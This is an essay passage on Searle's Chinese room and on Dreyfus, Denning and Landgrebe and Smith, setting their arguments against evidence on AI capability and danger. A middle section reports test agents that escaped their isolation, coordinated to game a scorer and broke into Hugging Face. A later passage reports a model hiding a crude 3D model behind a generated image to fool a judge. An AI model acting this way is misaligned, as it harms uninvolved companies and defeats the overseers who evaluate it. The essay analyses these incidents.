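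Searle tested this by imagining that he did the program's job himself. He sits in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing and a book of rules in English. He knows no Chinese. People outside pass in more Chinese symbols, and the rules, which identify symbols only by their shape, tell him which ones to pass back. He doesn't know that the symbols coming in are stories and questions, or that the ones going out are answers. Eventually the rules are so good, and he follows them so well, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand a word. Searle argued that a computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so it doesn't understand Chinese either.

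Earlier writers had used similar scenes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* mentions a 1961 Soviet story in which 1,400 mathematics students fill a stadium and pass binary numbers to one another for four hours. The next day they learn that together they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian. The oldest version is by the philosopher Gottfried Leibniz (1646–1716), who imagined walking around inside a thinking machine as large as a mill and finding only parts pushing one another, with nothing that explained a perception. But a visitor to an enlarged brain would also find only cells and chemicals, so failing to see a mind among the parts is weak evidence that there isn't one.

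### The argument in steps

The scene in the room is an illustration. Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, set out the argument it supports:

1. Computer programs are formal. They manipulate symbols by their form alone, which Searle calls syntax.
2. Human minds have contents. Thoughts are about things, and words mean something to the people who use them, which he calls semantics.
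3. Syntax by itself is not enough to produce semantics.
4. Therefore running a program is not enough to produce a mind.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and few people deny that programs are formal or that thoughts have meanings. The dispute is mostly about whether form alone can produce meaning. Searle's main evidence that it cannot is the example of the man in the room. Searle also pointed out that the man might treat the Chinese symbols as chess moves while someone looking through the window took them for stock-market predictions. Nothing in the symbols determines which reading is correct, so any meaning they have must come from the people who use them.

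Searle argued against what he called "strong AI", the view that a computer with the right program literally has a mind. He had no objection to "weak AI", the use of computers as tools for studying the mind. Neither term refers to how capable a machine is, so a computer could outperform every human expert without making strong AI true.

He also did not claim that only living things can think. He wrote that brains are machines and that they think. From the premise that brains cause minds, he concluded that anything else with a mind would need causal powers at least equal to the brain's, much as an electric motor must match a petrol engine's power to drive a car as fast. He considered whether silicon could have those powers an open factual question, like whether photosynthesis could work without chlorophyll.

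Searle's argument covers neural networks as well as the hand-written rules of Schank's day. When he wrote in 1990, some researchers hoped that neural networks, which adjust the connections between many simple units, would not be vulnerable to it. He answered with a "Chinese gym", a hall full of English speakers who each do the work of one unit. No one in the hall knows Chinese, and one man with a rule book could do the same calculations in sequence. Today's language models are neural networks running on digital computers, so the argument applies to them too, if it is sound.

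### The main replies

According to the systems reply, the man does not understand Chinese, but the whole system does, which includes him, the rules, the stored symbols and the scratch paper. Searle responded by supposing that the man memorises everything, does all the calculations in his head and works outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he would still not know the Chinese word for hamburger. Searle added that if any process with inputs, outputs and a program in between could understand, we might have to say that the stomach understands.

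His answer assumes that a person must understand whatever any process inside them understands. The philosopher Jack Copeland objected that parts of our brains solve equations to help us catch a ball, even though we could not solve them ourselves. David Cole and Ned Block argued that a man who had memorised the program would be like a person with two personalities, one speaking only English and the other only Chinese. Cole asked what would happen if people asked the room ordinary questions in Chinese, such as how tall it was or what it had eaten for breakfast. The answers would not describe Searle's height or his breakfast, and he would not be their author. So his ignorance of Chinese may show only that he is not the one who understands it.

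These objections expose a gap in Searle's answer, but they don't establish that anyone in the room understands Chinese. Penrose, among others, found it implausible that a second mind could exist in a man's head without affecting his own consciousness. The scale of the example also makes intuitions about it unreliable. A man doing a current language model's calculations by hand, at one a second, would need many lifetimes to produce a single word.

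Defenders of the robot reply accept that a computer shut in a room knows nothing about hamburgers, and propose giving it a body. With a camera, wheels and arms, it could learn what words refer to, as children do. Searle replied that by adding causal contact with the world, they concede that manipulating symbols is not enough. He then imagined himself inside the robot, where some of the Chinese symbols come from the camera and others drive the motors. He doesn't know that, and he understands as little as before. Defenders of the reply think meaning consists partly in the causal links between symbols and things. On their view, the robot as a whole has those links whether or not the man inside knows about them, so Searle's answer has the same weakness as his answer to the systems reply.

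In the brain-simulator reply, the program copies every nerve-cell firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker who is reading the story. Supporters of this reply argue that if we say the machine doesn't understand, we have to say the same of the speaker. Searle responded by imagining the man operating a huge network of water pipes, with a valve for every connection in the brain. After he has turned all the right taps, the Chinese answer comes out. Searle said that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, because the pipes copy the pattern of the firings but not the brain's power to cause mental states. He thought it was a general mistake to confuse simulating a process with duplicating it, since a computer simulation of digestion can't digest a pizza.

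The dispute is over whether thought is like digestion in this respect. A simulation of digestion leaves out the physical product, but simulations of some other processes produce the real thing. For example, a program that simulates a clerk adding up a column of figures will produce the actual total. Searle may be right that such a program has no experience of adding, but the total is still correct, which is enough for someone who wants only the total.

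### What Searle grants

Searle's Chinese room argument assumes that the program answers well, so anyone who uses it to argue that computers will fail at conversation, law or science has misread it. Searle even sided with AI researchers against people who say that computers may handle numbers but will never fall in love or have a sense of humour. He agreed with the researchers' complaint that such critics keep changing the standard. In his view, a computer that adds and a computer that prints "I love you, Suzy" are equally mindless, so there is no point in looking for a special task at which computers must fail.

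In 2014, Searle allowed that appropriate behaviour is enough for many purposes. If a computer can fly aeroplanes, drive cars and win at chess, he asked, "who cares if it is totally nonconscious?" (quoted in Hibbard, 2014, *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can’t Know"*).

So Searle denies that machines have minds, but not that they can be powerful. An argument against powerful AI would also need the premise that some intellectual work requires real understanding. That might be true. MIRI, a research organisation that studies the risks of advanced AI, accepts in *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) that we know too little about consciousness to rule out that human-level planning requires it. But Searle gave no reason to believe the premise, and in his thought experiment he assumes that conversation is possible without understanding. The proofs of 2026 are evidence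 that mathematics is too.

### From no mind to no danger

Searle tried to get a practical conclusion from the argument anyway. His review "What Your Computer Can't Know" appeared in the New York Review of Books in October 2014. One of the two books under review was *Superintelligence*, in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that machines far more intelligent than people might destroy humanity. MIRI quotes the central passages, which amount to this argument:

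1. Computers are not conscious.
2. Without consciousness there are no real beliefs, desires or motives.
3. A machine that set out on its own to destroy us would need a real motive for doing so.
4. Therefore such machines are not a real danger.

Searle wrote that these machines have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency". He could easily imagine a conscious person programming robots to kill every human in sight, but he thought it unrealistic that the robots would decide to do so on their own.

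The claim that computers are not conscious goes further than the Chinese room argument. In 1990 Searle said that a computer's hardware might give off consciousness as it gives off heat. He thought this scientifically out of the question but admitted that his argument was not meant to refute it. A participant in a 2022 Effective Altruism Forum discussion, *Searle vs Bostrom*, complains that the review relies on comparing human thought to a laptop's spell-checker, which can hardly settle what every possible computer lacks. Still, nobody has shown that any computer is conscious, and the rest of the argument can be examined assuming that none ever will be.

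Jobst Landgrebe, who founded an AI company, and Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, reach a similar conclusion from different premises. They think nobody can describe a will mathematically, and that a computer can run only what somebody has described mathematically. Smith says in Digital Trends' *Why AI will never rule the world* that a machine that cannot have a will cannot have an evil will, and "without an evil will, there's nothing to be afraid of." He accepts that people may fear machines as they fear guns, but says the evil is then in whoever builds or uses them. In *Sam Harris and the Myth of Machine Intelligence*, Landgrebe and Smith list the dangers they take seriously, including surveillance by companies and states, manipulation of what people see online, and social credit systems that reward and punish citizens for their conduct.

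Luciano Floridi, the Oxford philosopher who wrote the other book Searle reviewed, shared Searle's low opinion of machine minds. In a letter to The New York Review of Books, Floridi wrote that digital systems can neither think nor know and are no cleverer than a toaster. But he thought they were outperforming people at more and more tasks, because people had rebuilt the world to suit machines. For him, the pressing problem was what these surroundings enabled them to do. Searle's published reply addressed Floridi's theory of information but not this point.

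### Playing to win without wanting to win

In the review, Searle also said that Deep Blue had not literally played chess when it beat Kasparov. He argued that Kasparov had to be conscious of playing and of many other things, such as a threat to his queen, in order to play and win, while the computer was conscious of nothing.

Suppose Searle is right that machines have no understanding and no motives. A chess program lists its possible moves, its opponent's possible replies, its own next moves after each reply, and so on for as many steps as time allows. It scores how favourable each resulting position is, then chooses the move that leads to the best score it can secure if the opponent plays as well as possible. Nothing in this procedure is a desire to win. But if the opponent blocks one attack, the program switches to another, and it will give up its queen if that leads to checkmate. Asking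 what would help it win is therefore a good way to predict its next move.

The word "motive" can mean felt desire or goal-directed behaviour. Felt desire is an experience, such as hunger or ambition. Goal-directed behaviour means choosing actions for their effect on some outcome, and changing them when circumstances change. In people the two usually go together. A chess program has goal-directed behaviour but, if Searle is right, no felt desire.

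Bostrom's argument depends only on how a machine behaves. According to MIRI, his definition of superintelligence leaves open whether such a machine would be conscious. In a footnote, he disagrees with Searle about whether a machine could have "true intentionality", the quality of being about something, but considers the question irrelevant to the book. Searle mentions neither passage. MIRI asks readers to imagine being trapped on a giant chessboard where Deep Blue steers a mechanical knight that can crush them. They would want to know how good Deep Blue is at winning, not whether it really counts as a chess player.

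Malice is unnecessary too. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the reason in a reply that MIRI quotes. Imagine a system that can set n quantities in the world, x₁ to xₙ, and chooses them to maximise an objective U that depends on only the first k:

maximise U(x₁, …, xₖ), where k < n.

The system will often push the remaining quantities to extreme values, because U does not penalise this. For example, a program might run a factory with the goal of maximising output. If every tonne of waste it tips into the river allows slightly more production, and U has no term for the river, the best plan is to tip in as much as possible, even though the program has no motive to harm the fish. Russell added that a sufficiently capable system will also tend to keep itself running and acquire resources, because both help with almost any task.

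MIRI's real-world example is Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 because of faulty software. The case shows that software can do great damage without anyone intending harm. It is weaker evidence for Bostrom's worry, because the software was broken rather than finding clever ways around obstacles. For years, defenders of Searle could fairly say that nobody had seen a computer find such workarounds in the real world, against the interests of people who had never agreed to take part.

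### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, when hundreds of them broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform people use to share AI models. Agents are AI models that work through a task in many steps, running commands and using software. OpenAI invited investigators from METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, and from Redwood Research, a safety research group. Their findings are in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

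OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had exercises that the test's designers had unintentionally made impossible to solve. These agents looked for a general way to pass without solving anything. They divided up the work, and one agent sent out hundreds of assignments. Some risked their own scores by running experiments to get information for the others. About 700 went on to take part in the attack on Hugging Face. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the automatic scorer worked, and less to steal answers. Agents joined in even though they recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

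The investigators had six days at OpenAI and far more text than they could read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. The counts are estimates, but the outline comes from the agents' own messages and from about 1,300 transcripts of their reasoning and actions.

The attack resulted from a mistake. The agents had already found a way to produce answers that would have passed, but they did not rely on it because they had concluded from a published paper that the scorer would also check how they obtained the answers. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built that check. METR writes that the agents "believed" in it, a word Searle would accept only as a metaphor. The metaphor still explains the events, because the agents' reasoning contained a false statement about the scorer and they chose actions that would make sense if it were true. Those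 actions harmed a company that had nothing to do with the test.

Some of the messages read as if the agents had feelings. One wrote, on finding the others, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". Searle would have been right to warn against taking this at face value, since a model trained on human writing can produce an exclamation without being excited. But the harm doesn't depend on whether the agents felt anything. In either case, the intruders got into Hugging Face's systems and its staff had to deal with them. Searle's point that observers can interpret symbols however they like doesn't change this, because the break-in would have happened even if someone read all 70,000 messages as moves in a chess game.

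The incident is far from the catastrophe that Bostrom described. The agents' activity fell away within days, after many of their runs had ended, and nothing in METR's findings suggests that they were trying to harm humanity. But the incident refutes the inference from "no real motives" to "no danger unless a person intends it". Hibbard objected to that inference in 2014, writing that the danger of AI is in its behaviour and that consciousness is irrelevant to that danger. Consciousness would still matter for other reasons, because people would have duties towards the agents if they could suffer.

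### Who is to blame, and who can fix it

Someone who agrees with Searle can answer that people caused the agents' behaviour. Levine's *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords* summarises Searle's view that computers, like other tools from fires to nuclear reactions, endanger us only when people misuse them. OpenAI's staff trained the models, chose the test and set up the systems on which it ran. The agents could find one another because they shared a software store that was not designed to keep its users apart. On this view, the term "rogue agents" makes bad engineering sound better than it is, and blaming the agents excuses the company for a problem that people caused and must fix.

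This is correct about responsibility. An agent can't pay compensation or redesign a test, and a company that could blame its software for a break-in would have less reason to prevent the next one.

A machine's lack of motives does not make the danger any smaller. Smith's comparison with guns fits cases in which somebody uses a machine to achieve a harmful aim. Nobody at OpenAI wanted to attack Hugging Face or told the agents to. The agents arrived at the attack while pursuing a score. Levine's nuclear example is closer to this case, but it supports the opposing view, because people are right to fear a meltdown even though a reactor has no will and its operators are responsible for it.

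Leaving the remedy to people also requires that they can predict what a trained system will pursue and stop it when they are wrong. This is easy with a chess program, because its programmers wrote down what counts as winning and it can only move pieces. OpenAI's agents could take a wider range of actions, and their goals came from training that no one can read line by line. Even if everything Searle said about minds is correct, people still have to make sure that such systems pursue what their makers intend, as Bostrom and Russell recommended.

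## Dreyfus and Denning: the claim that human skill cannot be put into a machine

The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus doubted that a program could answer questions as well as a person, which Searle assumed for the sake of argument. Dreyfus argued that skilled people rely on knowledge they cannot put into words, so programmers cannot put it into a program either. The computer scientist Peter Denning now makes a similar case against language models. Unlike Searle, both men predict that machines will fail at particular kinds of work, so their argument can turn out to be wrong.

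### Knowing how to ride a bicycle

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person uses but cannot fully put into words. In *Tacit Knowing*, the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962) gave the example of riding a bicycle. He knew how to ride but could not explain how he kept his balance.

A physicist can tell them. A bicycle leaning at an angle θ stays up if it is turning in a circle of radius

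r = v² / (g tan θ),

where v is its speed and g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 5 metres per second and a lean of 5 degrees, the radius is about 29 metres. A rider who starts to tip to the left therefore has to steer left, and more sharply if the bicycle is leaning further or going more slowly. Children do this without the formula, while a physicist who knows it but has never ridden will fall off.

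In *Why We Don't Know Know-How*, Denning discusses a video in which the engineer Destin Sandlin tries to ride a bicycle whose handlebars turn the front wheel the wrong way. Sandlin understood exactly what was different about the bicycle but still had to learn to ride again.

These cases show that having a skill is different from being able to state its rules. They don't show that the skill has no rules, since the formula describes what every cyclist does. They also leave open whether a machine could learn to ride.

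### Dreyfus's argument against rules

In the early 1960s most AI researchers wrote symbolic programs and expected enough explicit facts and rules to produce intelligence. Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, predicted that by 1967 a computer would be world chess champion and would have proved an important new theorem. Dreyfus attacked this optimism in *Alchemy and AI* (1965), which he wrote for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, and again in his book *What Computers Can't Do* (1972).

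Dreyfus based his argument on how experts behave. A learner driver may follow a rule about when to change gear, while an experienced driver sizes up the road and reacts, usually without considering alternatives. Dreyfus later described this as the difference between "knowing-that" and "knowing-how", and he thought conscious, step-by-step reasoning was a fairly small part of intelligence.

Dreyfus also argued that rules cannot determine by themselves when they apply. The script in Schank's story program described what usually happens in a restaurant. It doesn't cover a waiter fainting, so the programmer has to add a rule for when to abandon the script. That rule will have exceptions too, and so will the rules for handling those. According to Dreyfus, people escape this regress because their goals, bodies and culture already make some things stand out, so they never start from a neutral list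 of facts. A thirsty person notices the glass of water, and someone who grew up in a country knows without thinking how close to stand to a stranger there.

Dreyfus thought that AI researchers had taken four assumptions for granted and needed at least one to be true: that the brain works by something like on-off switches, that the mind follows formal rules, that all knowledge can be expressed in such rules, and that the world consists of independent facts. The third is the hardest to refute because even if people don't think in rules, a machine might still use rules to do what they do, as the bicycle formula suggests. The AI pioneer John McCarthy held roughly this view. Dreyfus answered that nobody had given a good reason to believe that rules could express all human knowledge.

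But nobody had disproved it either. Turing considered a similar objection in 1950, under the heading "informality of behaviour". He replied that we know of no circumstances in which we could say, "We have searched enough. There are no such laws." Dreyfus had good reasons to think that writing the rules would be extremely hard, but he did not prove that no such rules exist.

### Chess, driving and the fate of hand-written rules

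In 1965 Dreyfus said that no computer could yet play a decent game of chess, though people often remember him as saying that a computer would never play chess. He also reported, with some relish, that a ten-year-old had beaten the leading program. The AI researcher Seymour Papert then arranged a match between Dreyfus and a newer program, Mac Hack, which Dreyfus lost. A computing society's bulletin made fun of him in a headline, and he complained in print that he had never said computers would not play chess.

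Dreyfus's complaint was fair. Simon's forecast was the one that failed, since Deep Blue did not beat Kasparov until thirty years after Simon's deadline. But Deep Blue's victory exposes a weakness in Dreyfus's argument. He was probably right that grandmasters rely more on a trained sense of the position than on search, but Deep Blue, as Mounk noted, got expert results without that sense. Dreyfus responded that chess is an isolated domain, cut off from the rest of human life. This is true, and it is a good reason to doubt that a chess program could do work outside such a domain, such as running a restaurant.

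Dreyfus did worse on driving. Lowney (2026) recounts in *The Rise of the Machine* that Dreyfus claimed computers could never drive cars, because driving depends on skills that nobody can set out as explicit instructions. Lowney adds that another critic, Harry Collins, also used driving as an example of what computers would never do, but he thought the limit was "collective tacit knowledge", which belongs to a society more than to any individual. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities. They keep to areas that their makers have mapped, and people sometimes help them remotely, so they can't drive everywhere a human can. Their makers relied heavily on training with recorded examples, not on writing down everything a driver knows.

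Dreyfus was largely right about hand-written rules. Researchers ridiculed him in the 1960s, but by the early 1990s most of them had stopped assuming that human thought consists mainly of manipulating symbols by rule. They changed their minds because of their own failures, with little influence from him. In 2007 he said, "I figure I won and it's over—they've given up."

### How Dreyfus judged neural networks

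Dreyfus aimed his argument at programs that represent knowledge as symbols and rules. In 1965 he treated it as an argument against AI in general, because he did not foresee any other kind of program succeeding. Because of neural networks, he later had to distinguish the argument against symbolic programs from an argument against all AI.

Dreyfus objected to rules about restaurants, chairs and chess positions, so his argument does not directly apply to neural networks. They run on digital computers and every step is arithmetic, but their programmers write rules for multiplying and adding numbers, not rules about restaurants. In 1992 Dreyfus accepted that such methods could capture some of the "tendencies" and "attitudes" that he thought expertise required.

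Dreyfus did not think they were enough. In a 2007 paper he criticised the robots of Rodney Brooks, who had also rejected symbolic AI, for responding only to fixed features of their surroundings and never learning what mattered in a new situation. He wrote that a successful program would have to model how people live in the world, including their "needs, desires, pleasures, pains, ways of moving, cultural background". This set a very demanding condition for success, but the older Dreyfus was no longer arguing that no machine could succeed.

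### Denning's five domains

Denning, by contrast, applies the argument to neural networks. He is a former president of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main American society for computer scientists, and is best known for his work on how operating systems manage memory. His book *Turing's Mistake* (Denning 2027) has a chapter called "The AGI Illusion". The publisher's announcement, *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*, summarises his case. The mistake in the book's title is Turing's supposed belief that intelligence can exist without a body and so can emerge in software.

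Denning names five domains of tacit knowledge that he says "elude machine learning":

- common sense
- everyday dealings with other people and the environment
- feelings and perceptions
- performance skills, such as playing the violin
- social and historical culture

Denning's example for common sense is Cyc, a project Douglas Lenat started in the 1980s to turn what everybody knows into statements a computer could use. After 40 years it held 25 million entries. Denning says even this was not enough to make computer programs experts, and that Cyc confirmed that much of what makes people experts "cannot be articulated as propositions".

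He explains the failure by what he calls the representation problem, which amounts to this argument:

1. A computer can use only data and instructions that exist in some physical form it can recognise and process.
2. Tacit knowledge resists being put into such a form.
3. Human-level intelligence depends on tacit knowledge.
4. Therefore no computer will have human-level intelligence.

Denning still considers AI dangerous. He expects networks of AI agents to develop a machine intelligence of their own, generally below human level but able to cause severe problems, and he considers this a greater threat than a takeover by superintelligent machines. He warns that it may be impossible to align the agents reliably with what people want, because they cannot read the unspoken context behind human instructions. Denning thinks machines' lack of human understanding is part of the danger, whereas Searle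 inferred from their lack of minds that they were no danger. OpenAI's agents, which attacked an outside company over a scoring check that did not exist, fit Denning's description better than Searle's.

### Learning what nobody can state

The main reply to both men is that a machine can acquire from examples what nobody can state as rules. A neural network turns an input x into an output f(x; w), where w stands for its weights, the strengths of the connections between its units. Its designers collect N examples, each pairing an input xᵢ with the right output yᵢ, and measure the network's average error:

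L(w) = (1/N) Σ error(f(xᵢ; w), yᵢ).

A training program then changes every weight slightly to reduce L, and repeats this very many times. For a language model, xᵢ is a stretch of text and yᵢ is the word or fragment that came next. A network for riding a bicycle could be trained on recordings of speed, lean and steering. It would learn to steer toward the side the bicycle is falling to, although nobody had given it the formula or could find it by reading the weights.

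Denning's second premise is ambiguous. If "putting knowledge into a form the computer can process" means that a person writes it down, then tacit knowledge does resist it, but trained networks don't need anyone to write the knowledge down. If it means only that some physical state holds the knowledge, then he needs to explain why no physical state could hold tacit knowledge. He has trouble doing so, because he says that tacit knowledge is embodied, and a body is physical. He also predicts that neural networks will form a "machine tacit knowledge" that people cannot understand. So he accepts that a machine can hold knowledge that nobody has put into words, and his remaining claim is that this knowledge will differ from ours.

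Cyc is very good evidence for the narrower conclusion that people cannot give a machine common sense by typing it in. Its failure was specific to that method, since language models answer everyday questions about spilt coffee and missed trains without people entering the facts one at a time.

The reply has a limit, though, because a network can learn only what its examples contain. A film of a violinist records the path of the bow but not the pressure of the fingers, and training on the film alone will not recover everything it leaves out. Whether a machine can learn tacit knowledge therefore depends on whether that knowledge leaves traces the machine can record. Human apprentices face the same restriction. Denning says that a virtuoso cannot describe to a pupil how to produce beautiful music, yet some pupils do become virtuosos. They learn by watching, listening, practising and hearing their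 mistakes, and a machine can in principle do those things too. A pupil's human body and brain may make the learning much easier, but that is a reason to expect machines to need more examples or better sensors.

### Context, bodies and culture

Denning answers that words are only symbols for meanings, which depend on context. Context determines whether a remark is sarcastic or sincere, and whether to be tactful or make a joke. Each context rests on earlier conversations, which rest on others, in a pattern he calls "endless and fractal". He thinks larger language models will never acquire the embodied knowledge we call culture.

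However, nobody has followed that pattern to its end. A new employee can understand a joke about last year's office party with enough background, without tracing every conversation behind it. If an endless regress prevented understanding, people could not understand one another either. The relevant questions are how much context a task requires and whether the machine can obtain it.

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI models tasks that staff at the research organisation Epoch AI do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards staff apply to colleagues. The models had to find the relevant context themselves. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average in October 2026. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) then tested six models, including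 the two in the title, and none met the standard for an employee. These results support Denning's claim as a description of present systems. But a model that meets about two-thirds of the requirements is finding much of the context, which would be surprising if machines could not access it.

The argument from bodies mixes two claims. The first is that a robot without a biological body can't know how a musician feels while playing. That may be true, but it raises the same difficulty as Searle's argument, because the audience hears only the playing. The second is that people use bodily sensations as information. A cook can feel when dough is ready, and a nurse may notice that a patient's skin is clammy. A machine without suitable sensors lacks that information, which could make it worse at the job. But engineers can add sensors, so the second claim is more about equipment and training than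 about what machines can ever do.

### Testing the claim on paid work

Denning says that "performance skills in thousands of domains cannot be communicated to machines." Freelance work is a reasonable place to look for such skills, since clients pay for judgment and taste as well as technical knowledge. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built a test from 240 projects, most of which freelancers had already been paid to do. The projects include product designs, animations, architectural plans, sound editing and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, and some had taken over 100 hours.

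An AI agent receives the client's brief and the same files the professional had. For each project, three human evaluators compare its work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it. The main score, the automation rate, is the percentage of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's.

Mazeika and colleagues first tried giving evaluators a detailed checklist for each project. They found that work could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design, so they asked for an overall judgment instead. The evaluators were using standards that nobody had fully written down. The index therefore tests whether machines can meet tacit standards, which Denning and Dreyfus say is impossible.

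In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, scored 2.5%. Evaluators found that 46% of the agents' submissions were poor and 36% were incomplete. Failures included an eight-second video for a client who wanted eight minutes, and a house whose appearance changed from one view to the next. At that point a follower of Dreyfus could have cited the index as strong support, though the results did not quite match what the theory predicts. Agents failed partly because of corrupted files, which have nothing to do with tacit skill, and they sometimes matched professionals at designing logos and making sound effects, which involve taste.

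By mid-2026 the best score was 15.8%, from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The rise reflects better set-ups as well as better models, because the testers now gave each agent access to more than 30 professional applications and had a second agent criticise its work before submission. Most of the work was still below a professional's standard. For example, Fable 5 redesigned an engagement ring much better than earlier models had, but the prongs holding the stone looked careless on close inspection.

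The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace the human evaluators with an AI judge. The judge ranked the models in about the right order but scored them far too high, giving GPT-5.5 17.9% when people gave it 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had covered up a crude 3D model of a bathroom with an attractive picture from an image generator. A judge had to open the 3D file and look around to notice this, and AI systems were still bad at operating that kind of software. The machines also lacked the skill of recognising good work, which an experienced client does almost without thinking.

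Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in November 2026, and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best score had risen more than sixteenfold in thirteen months. On about two projects in five, an AI system now meets a standard that the people applying it cannot fully spell out, so it is no longer credible that machines cannot meet a standard just because it is tacit.

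Denning can still point to the other three projects in five, and to the work the index leaves out, including physical work, tutoring and other work with clients, and jobs done in a team. Those exclusions remove much of his second domain, everyday dealings with people and surroundings. The machines' abilities are also uneven by human standards. The Center for AI Safety found that projects which took people longer were no harder for AI. Agents finished some long coding and digital art projects in minutes but couldn't reliably transcribe music or test-play a fast video game. This fits Denning's view that machine intelligence will be alien to ours, though a client who gets an acceptable floor plan has little reason to care about that. But the evidence shows no sign of a fixed ceiling, which an impossibility argument would need.

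### Robots and manual skill

The claim may be strongest for work done with the hands. Roboticists such as Hans Moravec and Rodney Brooks realised early that the skills people use without thinking would be the hardest to reproduce. This is partly because machines learn from examples. People have written an enormous amount of text that language models can learn from, but have kept very few records of what a plumber's hands feel when a thread starts to slip. A robot can collect such records by practising, but practice takes time and breaks things. A robot also has to respond at once, whereas an agent working on a floor plan can spend hours revising it.

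The latest general-purpose models are improving here too. Anthropic reports "substantial progress on robotics evaluations" in its pre-release testing of Fable 5.2, and *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (Gangwar, 2026) gives those gains as much prominence as the ones in programming. However, a model can make progress on an evaluation and still have little skill, and a comparison with tradespeople on paid jobs would be much stronger evidence. These results do not show a robot matching a good plumber, nurse or violinist across the range of their work.

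A sceptic can therefore reasonably doubt that robots will soon have skilled hands, but it is harder to argue that they never will. The AAAI panel saw no intrinsic obstacles to robots that perform at the human level, and Denning's own example does not show one. He objects that a robot that observed and imitated skilled musicians could not grasp how they feel, but he does not claim that it would play badly.

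Clumsy robots would not rule out powerful AI either, because AI could be powerful through intellectual work alone. Lawyers and architects seldom need skilled hands, so a machine that matched them at their jobs would be powerful even if it could not repair a tap.

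## Landgrebe and Smith: the claim that intelligence cannot be modelled

Denning doubts that anyone can put human skill into a form a computer can process. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Landgrebe and Smith (2025) doubt, more generally, that anyone can mathematically model the system that produces human intelligence. They conclude that AGI is impossible, however much data and computing power its builders have. The book first appeared in 2022, a few months before ChatGPT, and the second edition keeps its core argument. In October 2026 they defended that argument again in an essay that takes recent AI into account.

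### The argument

As Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, restate it, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. A computer can only carry out algorithms, and an algorithm puts a mathematical model into practice.
2. Human intelligence comes from a complex system, the human organism in its natural and social surroundings.
3. Nobody can obtain an adequate mathematical model of a complex system.
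4. A computer can reproduce what a complex system does only if it has such a model.
5. Therefore no computer will ever have human-level intelligence.

Landgrebe and Smith define AGI to include any AI that copes with the problems of the human world about as well as people do. That is close to powerful AI, so their argument, if it works, rules out more than conscious machines.

Landgrebe and Smith use "complex" as a technical term. They contrast complex systems with "logic systems", such as a pendulum clock, whose behaviour explicit equations can capture. A complex system evolves, and its parts change one another's behaviour. Several forces act in it at once, energy keeps flowing through it so that it never settles down, and even the range of states it could be in changes over time. The weather is complex in this sense, whereas a laptop, with its billions of transistors, is only complicated.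 Mathematicians can model parts of a complex system for limited purposes. In *Why machines do not understand*, Landgrebe and Smith (2023) say that machines can at best partially emulate the human mind, as a forecast emulates the weather.

Landgrebe and Smith call their position a strict materialism, and their argument does not depend on a soul or any other non-physical ingredient. Unlike Penrose, they do not claim that some process in the brain is impossible to compute. They allow that a computer could run the right equations from the right starting conditions, but they think nobody will ever have those equations and conditions.

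### A gamble with a misleading average

The formal part of their case is about ergodicity. A process is ergodic, for some quantity X, if the average of X along one very long history equals its average over all possible histories:

lim (T → ∞) (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ X(t) dt = E[X].

The left side is the average one observer would record over a very long time. E[X] is the average over every way things could have gone. Rolls of a fair die are ergodic, since one person who rolls it for a year and a stadium full of people who roll once each will both get an average near 3.5. In a non-ergodic process, the two averages can differ.

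Landgrebe and Smith take their example from the physicist Ole Peters. Each round of a gamble multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal chance. The average factor is

½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05,

which looks like a gain of 5% a round. But one win and one loss together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so the typical factor per round in the long run is √0.9, or about 0.949. That is a loss of about 5% a round.

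Suppose many players start with £100 each. After two rounds, about a quarter of them have £225, half have £90 and a quarter have £36. The average is £110.25, although three in four players have lost money. After 100 rounds, the expected wealth is about £13,000, while a player with 50 wins and 50 losses has 52 pence. A tiny number of lucky players account for the high average.

The gamble shows why averages can mislead, but it doesn't show that non-ergodic processes are impossible to model. Two numbers and a coin toss describe this one completely. A statistician could even find the 5% loss from one player's records by averaging the logarithm of the factor in each round. Landgrebe and Smith respond that the example is simple and that real complex systems lack its regularity. That may be true, but then the obstacle to modelling is irregularity, and they have to show separately that human intelligence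 is too irregular to model.

### When the future differs from the training data

Landgrebe and Smith use non-ergodicity to argue that machine learning cannot deliver AGI. The average error that training reduces, for a model f and n examples, is called the empirical risk:

R̂ₙ(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where ℓ measures how bad each error is. Users care about the true risk, which is the expected error on cases the model has yet to meet:

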